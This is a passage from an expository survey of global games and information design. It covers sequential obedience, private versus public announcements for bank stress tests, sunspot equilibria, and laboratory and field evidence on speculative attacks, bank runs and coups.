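When L exceeds M, both limits shrink to zero with δ. When M exceeds L, private signals are much more powerful, because attacking is already Laplacian in the favourable state. With M = 3, L = 1 and π = 0.4, the organiser can say "go" in every favourable case and in unfavourable cases with a total probability of up to 0.2, even if the very favourable state is extremely rare. The guaranteed probability of an attack then approaches 0.6. At that limit, players who hear "go" assign probability two thirds to the favourable state, which is the prior at which attacking becomes Laplacian for these payoffs.

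### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues turn the idea of a random order into a general test. Ordinary obedience requires that a player who is advised to attack is willing to do so if everyone else follows their own recommendations. Sequential obedience is a stronger condition. It requires a random order, which may depend on the state, such that each player strictly prefers to attack when expecting only those earlier in the order to attack. The players know how the order is drawn but not their own place in it.

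They prove that the least equilibrium can produce a given outcome only if that outcome satisfies both kinds of obedience and gives each state its prior probability. These conditions are also sufficient if, in some state, attacking is dominant for everyone and everyone attacks with positive probability.

An order must exist because we can construct one. Nobody attacks at first, and players switch to attacking one at a time, each only when attacking becomes strictly better. This process leads to the least equilibrium. Each player who switches gains from attacking alongside those who switched earlier, and this remains true on average over all signals, so the order of switching satisfies the test.

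For the converse, the organiser draws a whole number from a nearly flat distribution and tells each player that number plus the player's place in the order. A player who hears 8 might be first after a draw of 7 or third after a draw of 5. A few players with low numbers are almost certain that attacking is dominant, and attacking spreads from them to players with higher numbers. Oyama's three-player example works the same way, except that staying out spreads instead of attacking.

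The test also confirms that 0.30 is the limit in the example. In their companion note, Morris and colleagues prove that the expected potential, which was used earlier to test robustness, must be at least zero in any outcome the least equilibrium can produce. If everyone attacks in all very favourable cases and in favourable cases with total probability m, the expected potential is δk − m(L − M)/2, which is zero at m = 0.2.

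Smaller attacks do not help, because those who join attack alongside fewer others. With M = 1 and L = 2, the potential in the favourable state is −0.5 if everyone attacks but −0.625 if half the players do, so an attack by half is harder to bring about than an attack by all.

The order can treat players differently. In an example by Morris and colleagues, investing costs one player 7 and the other 8. It returns 3 if the other player also invests, plus 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. An organiser who can choose the equilibrium can get an average of 1.9 players to invest. Under the worst equilibrium, the average approaches 1.5 with private signals and about 1.29 with public ones. To approach 1.5, the organiser puts the player with the lower cost first two thirds of the time, and the two players then always act alike even though their costs differ.

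### Can the organiser rely on private signals?

Private signals lose their advantage if players might compare them. Morris and colleagues consider an organiser who plans for both the worst equilibrium and the most damaging pattern of information sharing. The organiser can do no better than make a public announcement, so the guaranteed probability in the example falls back from 0.30 to 0.15.

The organiser may also need many different signals. If the number of different signals each player can receive has a fixed cap, and "nobody attacks" is a strict equilibrium in every state except the dominant one, the guaranteed probability of an attack approaches zero as the dominant state becomes rarer, even when M exceeds L. But in some games a few signals are enough. *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, calculates the best information for an investment game under the worst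 equilibrium, and in its two-player example each player needs at most three signals.

Private signals can also protect a regime from attack. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2021) models a continuum of players who decide whether to attack a regime that a designer wants to keep in place. The designer does best by telling some players the regime's true strength and telling others that it is slightly stronger, and does strictly worse with public signals.

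### Announcements to players who already have information

A regulator who publishes bank stress test results cannot choose what each investor knows beforehand. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study public announcements to a continuum of investors who also have private signals. The bank survives if the share of investors who fund it exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is its strength, so it always fails if θ is at most 0 and always survives if θ is above 1. The regulator commits to a disclosure rule and expects the worst rationalizable behaviour from investors. Funding the bank is the action the regulator wants, so it corresponds to attacking in the earlier example.

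They prove that the regulator loses nothing by using announcements after which all investors act alike. Suppose that, under any given rule, the regulator also reveals whether the bank would survive the worst behaviour under that rule. If it would survive, investors can exclude the cases in which funding would have lost them money, so everyone funds the bank. If it would not, nobody does. The bank survives in the same cases as before, and no investor is worse off.

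This does not mean the regulator should reveal θ. Investors must remain unsure whether others fund the bank because it is certain to survive or because they expect enough other investors to fund it. Investors' private information already makes their beliefs differ, as the organiser's scores did in the earlier example.

A pass-or-fail announcement is enough if higher private signals are always relatively more likely when the bank is stronger. A public announcement then cannot change which investors are more optimistic. Without this condition, a more detailed announcement can help. In one example, θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, and funding is worthwhile if the chance of survival is at least 52%. If the regulator passes every bank with θ above 0, investors see only a 50% chance that the bank can survive without their funding, so everyone may refuse to fund it.

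Each investor in this example also has one of two private signals. If the regulator also tells investors whether θ is within one sixth of 1, every bank with θ above 0 survives. When θ is outside that range, investors with one signal think the bank is about 53% likely to survive without help, so they fund it, and the others follow. When θ is within the range, those with the other signal are more confident and fund it first.

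A regulator who wants only to minimise the chance of failure may also do better by passing some weak banks and failing some stronger ones. If the errors in investors' private signals are small, the investors who are hardest to persuade can already rule out that the bank is one of the weakest, so passing a few of the weakest banks does not make those investors less confident. A simple cutoff is best if private signals satisfy the ranking condition and leave enough uncertainty, and if the regulator's benefit from saving a bank rises fast enough with its strength.

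### When recommendations are enough

Worst-case play is much less of a problem in congestion games, where players prefer options that fewer others choose. Koessler and colleagues study a continuum of identical players and a designer who observes the state. They assume that the game has a strictly concave potential in every state, so the potential curves downward as the distribution of actions changes. Each information structure then has only one equilibrium outcome.

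The designer can therefore use plain recommendations to obtain any outcome that satisfies ordinary obedience, whichever equilibrium the players choose. This result is exact for outcomes with finitely many possible distributions of players, all with rational shares, and the designer can approximate all the others. If the potential is only weakly concave, multiple equilibria may remain, but they all give the same expected total payoff.

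In the favourable state of the attack game, the potential curves upward instead. "Everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" can then both be equilibria after the same recommendation, so the designer has to use the more complicated private signals.

Information released over time may remove this difficulty even when players want to act alike. In *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023), a continuum of players can change their actions only at random times. The designer watches how many players choose the designer's preferred action and stays silent if enough do. Otherwise, the designer releases public information that will probably make players slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic.

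Repeated small increases in confidence would move players towards beliefs at which the preferred action is dominant. Players who foresee this choose that action earlier, so the designer doesn't need to release the information. The greatest equilibrium becomes the only one, without any private signals. The result still depends on there being a state in which the preferred action is dominant, and on players being able to see and respond to what others have done.

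### Random signals unrelated to payoffs

In economics, a sunspot is a random event that does not affect payoffs but may still affect behaviour because people expect others to respond to it. David Cass and Karl Shell introduced sunspot equilibria in 1983, and economists have since applied the idea to business cycles and bank runs.

A public coin toss is enough to decide the outcome of the attack game. Suppose everyone expects the others to attack on heads and stay out on tails. Everyone attacking and everyone staying out are both equilibria, so following the coin is one too. With a biased coin, the probability q of an attack can be anything from 0 to 1 at every prior.

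The coin only determines which existing equilibrium is played. With π = 0.9 and M = 1, each player's expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.8q, which is never more than the payoff when everyone always attacks.

Private random recommendations can do better in other games. In an example by Koessler and colleagues, players may join a platform that improves as more people use it, up to half the population, and then becomes congested. Staying out gives a payoff of 1, and every equilibrium without recommendations gives an average payoff of 1. A designer can raise that average to 4/3 by recommending, with probability two thirds, that half the players join, and otherwise that nobody does. Players told to join get 2. Those told to stay out think the two cases are equally likely, so joining would also give them 1 on average.

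### What if players see the sunspot with errors?

Suppose the sunspot is a continuous variable that each player sees with a very small independent error. If players attack above some cutoff, a player at the cutoff considers every f equally likely, for the same reason as in a global game. This player must be indifferent between attacking and the safe option. But when L exceeds M, the safe option is Laplacian at every π, so the player strictly prefers it and no such cutoff can exist. Such a sunspot therefore cannot affect the outcome, although "always attack" and "never attack" both remain equilibria.

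Players can avoid the problem if the sunspot has only a few clearly different values, as in the earlier example where they attacked on seeing red.

Mitkov (2025), in *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, shows how small errors in observing a sunspot can determine the probability of an attack if a defender responds to that probability. There is no uncertainty about the fundamentals. A continuum of players see a continuous sunspot with vanishingly small errors. At the same time, a defender who does not see the sunspot chooses how rewarding an attack will be. The players cannot observe this choice, and the defender cannot commit to it in advance. Mitkov assumes that the defender makes attacks less rewarding when they are more likely, and that attacking is Laplacian if the defender expects no attack but not if the defender is certain there will be one.

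Suppose attacking costs 0.2 and gives a prize if at least half the players attack. The defender can lower the prize from 1, but lowering it by x costs the defender x²/2. If the attack succeeds with probability q and the defender then loses the prize, the defender's best choice is a prize of 1 − q.

With a public sunspot, players are willing to attack together if the prize is at least 0.2, so any q up to 0.8 is possible. With private errors, the player at the cutoff thinks there is a 50% chance that enough others will attack. This player is indifferent only if the prize is 0.4, so q must be 0.6. A higher q would make the prize too small for this player to attack, and a lower q would make the player strictly prefer to attack.

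| Cost of attacking | Share needed for success | Possible q with a public sunspot | q with a private sunspot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

The probability changes gradually with the payoffs, whereas in a global game with very small errors it jumps at the cutoff. Mitkov applies his model to bank runs, where the defender is a policymaker who reschedules payments to depositors, and obtains a single probability of a run.

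This probability is unique only among equilibria in which players respond to the sunspot. In the example, "nobody attacks" is also an equilibrium, with the prize left at 1. The model therefore predicts how often attacks occur if people use sunspots, but not whether they will use them.

The result also depends on whether the defender can make the player at the cutoff indifferent. In the favourable state of the attack game, a defender who could lower M would have to lower it to exactly L. If M is below L even without any defence, this is impossible, and a continuous sunspot with small private errors again has no effect.

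## What do people do in experiments and in the field?

In laboratory experiments, nearly everyone attacks when conditions are better than some threshold and stays out when they are worse. People usually attack in a wider range of conditions than global-game theory predicts, and public information changes their thresholds only a little. In all of these experiments, some conditions make one action best whatever the others do. The basic attack game has no such conditions, so the experiments test it only indirectly.

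### Speculative attacks with fifteen players

The best-known experiment is in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the design in detail. Students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. Each chose between a safe action, worth 20 or 50 points, and a risky attack, worth Y points if enough of the group attacked and nothing otherwise.

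A computer picked Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y meant a larger prize and fewer attackers needed for success. In most sessions, an attack needed ten attackers to succeed at Y = 40, five at Y = 60, and only one at Y = 76 or above. Everyone saw Y when information was public, while under private information each student saw a different number within 10 points of Y. Each group faced ten values of Y in each of 16 rounds, and the safe payoff changed halfway through.

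Suppose the safe action pays 20 and everyone sees Y. For any Y between 20 and 76, "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria. The payoff-dominant rule is to attack when Y is at least 20, and the Laplacian rule is to attack when Y is at least 44. When Y is 44, an attack needs nine attackers to succeed. A student who considers every number of other attackers equally likely would put the chance of success at 7 in 15, which makes attacking worth about 20.5 points.

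About 92% of inexperienced students' strategies were consistent with a threshold and never used a dominated action. The share was about the same with public and private information. With public information, the theory also allows equilibria in which everyone attacks at Y = 40 but nobody does at Y = 60. Heinemann and colleagues attribute the absence of such equilibria to uncertainty about the other players, because a threshold is the best reply whether the others use thresholds or choose at random.

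Heinemann lists the estimated threshold for each group in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. The averages for the standard sessions are below. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how many attackers were needed for success. There were only two easy sessions for each type of information.

| Safe payoff | Success | Payoff-dominant threshold | Global-game prediction, public | Observed, public | Equilibrium, private | Observed, private |
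|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easy | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 20 | Hard | 20 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 50 | Easy | 50 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| 50 | Hard | 50 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

With public information, observed thresholds lie between the payoff-dominant and global-game values in 21 of the 22 cases. With private information, the equilibrium threshold predicts behaviour well when the safe action pays 20 but is too high when that action pays 50.

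The students were sometimes very confident that others would attack. In the last row, a student at the public threshold of about 53 risks 50 points to gain 3. This makes sense only if the student is about 94% sure that at least six others will attack. Under the Laplacian belief, the chance would be 60%. Heinemann and colleagues find that the public thresholds fit better if each student thinks every other student attacks with probability two thirds. But they arrived at that number after seeing the data, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

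The theory predicts the direction of changes in the threshold better than its level. When the safe action paid 20, making success harder raised the public threshold by about 11 points, roughly as much as the global-game solution predicts. The payoff-dominant threshold does not change, so the students were not simply choosing the best equilibrium.

### A unique equilibrium or a convention?

Groups with public information settled on similar thresholds. They might have differed widely if public information left the outcome to self-fulfilling expectations. In the hard sessions with a safe payoff of 20, the nine groups with public information had thresholds between 32 and 42, although anything from 20 to 76 was possible. The ten groups with private information had thresholds between 35 and 47.

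Heinemann and colleagues conclude that attacks are about equally predictable under public and private information. Public information mainly lowered the threshold, by about 3.6 points. A central bank that published more would therefore face slightly more attacks, but they would be no harder to predict. The increase in attacks is the opposite of what the theory implies for this game, where noisier private signals should make attacks more likely.

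A narrow spread does not prove that there is only one equilibrium, because each group might have settled on a convention, and similar students reading the same instructions could easily settle on similar ones. The order of the two halves also mattered, although a unique equilibrium would not depend on what the players had done earlier. When the safe action paid 20, groups that had started with that payoff had thresholds about 5 points higher than groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50.

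The experimenters explain this order effect using students' descriptions of their choices. Many said they attacked when Y exceeded the safe payoff by some fixed amount. With a safe payoff of 50, attacks succeed when Y is close to 50, so students learn to add only a small amount and keep doing so later.

Their reply to the broader worry is that thresholds respond to payoffs in the predicted direction, which there would be no reason to expect if the thresholds were arbitrary conventions. They think thresholds are stable, even when theory allows many equilibria, because people reason only a few steps ahead and are unsure of each other. They do not claim that students work out the equilibrium. This explanation seems right, but it means the experiment tests how people form expectations more than whether the equilibrium is unique.

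Behaviour did not reach the equilibrium even with more experience. Two groups played 40 rounds with private information and a safe payoff of 50, and their thresholds were 60 and 56, below the equilibrium of 66. Heinemann suggests that the students kept attacking too often because they all earned more that way. Higher stakes made participants more cautious. In one session with public information, where each point in two randomly selected decisions was worth a euro, the thresholds were about 47 and 57, compared with averages of 38 and 53 in the ordinary sessions.

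These experiments used small groups, so they provide limited evidence about a continuum of players. No group settled on a threshold that required more than 12 of the 15 to attack. Heinemann and colleagues compare this with experiments by John Van Huyck and coauthors, in which a good outcome required every member's cooperation. Pairs achieved it, but groups of 14 to 16 always ended up making the safest choice. In the basic attack game with M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1/2, the tipping fraction is five sixths, so it would be hard to get everyone to attack if larger groups behave like these.

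### Do people follow long chains of reasoning?

Rubinstein did not expect real players to behave as his theorem about the electronic mail game predicts, because the proof uses mathematical induction and he thought people do not reason that way. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of the game in the laboratory in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*. Researchers can follow behaviour at each step in a simpler game with a similar chain of deletions.

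Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) designed such a game for two players in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*. The safe action pays X, which is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. The risky action pays 80 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. Each player sees one of five signals, which narrows X to two or three neighbouring values.

After either of the two highest signals, the safe action is better whatever the other player does. A player with the middle signal might face someone with a higher signal, who will play safe, and so plays safe too. The same reasoning then applies to the second-lowest signal, and then to the lowest. In the only equilibrium, both players always play safe, although both would earn more from the risky action when X is low.

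Students played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with a random partner each round. In the final rounds, they chose the risky action 12% of the time after the lowest signal, but it took them about 30 rounds to reach that rate. Their written comments gave no sign that they had deleted strategies step by step. They seem to have stopped choosing the risky action because it kept earning them nothing.

When both players knew X, behaviour was similar at first, but more groups kept taking the risk. Across all rounds, students chose the risky action 62% of the time when X was 50, compared with 33% after the lowest private signal.

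To test whether learning explained the results, Cabrales and colleagues ran a second game with weaker incentives. In both games, when conditions most favour the risky action, it is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 62.5% likely to choose it. But in the second game a wrong choice loses 12 or 20 points instead of 30 or 50. Always playing safe is still the only equilibrium. Of eight groups with private signals, four ended up playing safe after the lowest signal, two always took the risk and two did so 60% and 66% of the time. A game with one equilibrium produced the variety of outcomes one would expect from a game with several, at least over 50 rounds.

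Cabrales and colleagues call Rubinstein's conjecture "partly right". The theory fails for beginners, and it can fail for experienced players if mistakes reduce their payoffs only slightly. Such small losses also explain why a population is so slow to abandon universal attack in the unfavourable state of the basic game.

Experiments can also test how people reason by giving players different payoffs. When all players have the same payoffs, the global-game prediction coincides with the best reply to the Laplacian belief, so an experiment cannot distinguish the two. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games where payoffs differ between players and the two predictions diverge, and found that the Laplacian rule predicted individual choices better. People may therefore use something like this rule directly, without the chain of deletions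 that justifies it in theory. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* also cites a 2021 experiment by Leif Helland and coauthors in which models of players who reason only a few steps often fitted behaviour better than the global-game equilibrium.

### Does more precise information help?

Global-game theory predicts that players with almost exact private signals will choose the risk-dominant action. In *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, Szkup and Trevino find that players instead move towards the efficient action.

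In one experiment, two players first choose how precise a signal to buy and then decide whether to attack a currency. One attacker is enough when conditions for an attack are very good, but both must attack when conditions are in a middle range. Over 92% of subjects used thresholds, and 40% bought the precision the theory predicts. Subjects with more precise signals attacked more often and more successfully. When subjects knew the conditions exactly, they attacked whenever a joint attack was worthwhile.

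Part of the effect may come from differences between people who buy better signals and people who don't. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino find that subjects who choose high-precision signals set lower thresholds than the theory predicts, while those who choose low-precision signals set higher ones. People willing to pay for information may be more confident that the other player will join them. The results with exact information are less open to this objection, but they come from pairs, which generally coordinate more easily than large groups.

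How players come to share information also matters. Heinemann describes a 2013 experiment by Qu with groups of 12. Investing paid 1,000 if enough of the group invested and nothing otherwise, while not investing paid 500. Each subject had a private signal of how many investors the project needed.

In one treatment, subjects first announced whether they intended to invest, and everyone saw the total. Most said they would, and the groups coordinated on a better outcome than without announcements. Morris and Shin's argument that players cannot take each other's encouragement at face value therefore seems too pessimistic for groups of this size. In another treatment, subjects first traded assets whose value depended on the project's success. The market price also helped them coordinate, but on a worse outcome than the average without a market.

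### Following an irrelevant signal

In *Sunspots in Global Games*, Heinemann and Moradi (2018) tested whether people would pay for a message they knew to be random. Their 176 subjects played in 22 groups of eight for 12 or 15 rounds, with ten decisions per round. The safe action paid 33 points. The risky action paid 58 if enough of the group chose it and 8 if not. The number required was random, with a mean of 4.5.

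Before choosing, each subject could pay 1 point to read a message that recommended one of the two actions. Everyone who read it saw the same recommendation, and both recommendations were equally likely. In eight groups, players knew how many of them had to choose the risky action for it to succeed. In the other 14, players got private signals of this number, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in six groups and 2 in eight.

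Following the message can be an equilibrium when information is public, but in the standard theory, players with private signals should ignore it. In seven of the 22 groups, following the message was the most common choice over some range of signals in at least one block of three rounds. Yet four of these seven groups had private signals, including the only two in which this happened in every block.

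Most groups came to ignore the message. The share of decisions that followed it fell from about 15% in the first three rounds to 7.5% in the last three. But in the groups with the noisiest signals, a growing share of subjects had a consistent strategy of following the message when their signals were intermediate.

Subjects also had to guess how many members of their group would read the message, and earned more for accurate guesses. On average they expected 1.79 followers, but there were only 0.87. Heinemann and Moradi argue that this overestimate explains the behaviour. When conditions are close to the borderline, people who follow the message regardless can decide whether the risky action succeeds. If you expect there to be such people, it is worth spending a point to find out what the message recommends and following it yourself.

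The experiment's design may have helped this mistake persist, because subjects learned after each round how many people had chosen the risky action but not how many had read the message. Traders in real markets often have the same problem because they can see that others are selling but not why.

Heinemann and Moradi also cite an experiment on bank runs by Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang, in which everyone received an irrelevant announcement for free. The announcement affected behaviour mainly in games where different groups were likely to reach different outcomes even without it. This suggests that a random signal has the most influence when payoffs and past experience give players little idea of what the others will do.

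### Coups d'état

Field data rarely show what participants knew or expected, so researchers have to rely more on the model. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* treats each country in each year as a separate game. Citizens first learn M, the average benefit of overthrowing the government. A coup attempt occurs if and only if M is positive. Each citizen then receives a private signal of the regime's strength, θ, and decides whether to join. The regime falls if the fraction who join, f, is at least θ. Participants gain M if the regime falls and lose L if it survives.

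Coup attempts have become less frequent over time, while their success rate has stayed fairly stable. This is one reason to model motives and regime strength separately. Stronger regimes, weaker motives, different information or changes in how people coordinate could all contribute to the pattern.

To tell these apart, the researchers use data on both attempts and successes, and let a country's characteristics affect M and θ separately. They also need exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that certain characteristics affect only one of the two. They use simulations to find the parameter values that make the observed attempts and outcomes most likely. In one version they treat citizens' signals as almost exact, and in another they estimate how precise the signals are.

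When signals are almost exact, the citizen at the cutoff puts the chance of success at 1 − θ. Setting the expected gain from joining to zero gives a critical strength of M/(M + L). With M = 1 and L = 2, regimes with strength below one third fall and stronger ones survive. If M rises to 2, the critical strength rises to one half. The researchers can therefore learn something about motives or regime strength from a change in success rates, but only if the equilibrium is unique.

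An equally important assumption in this model is that a coup would not have benefited the participants in any year without an attempt. If citizens would gain from a joint attack but stay at home because they expect others to do the same, the model would wrongly treat them as having no motive.

Treating each year separately also leaves out what people learn from earlier attempts, except where a country's measured characteristics reflect it. The order effect among students in Frankfurt and Barcelona suggests that such experience can matter. A country with a recent successful coup might face another because citizens now expect more people to join, even if neither the regime's strength nor the benefits of overthrowing it have changed.
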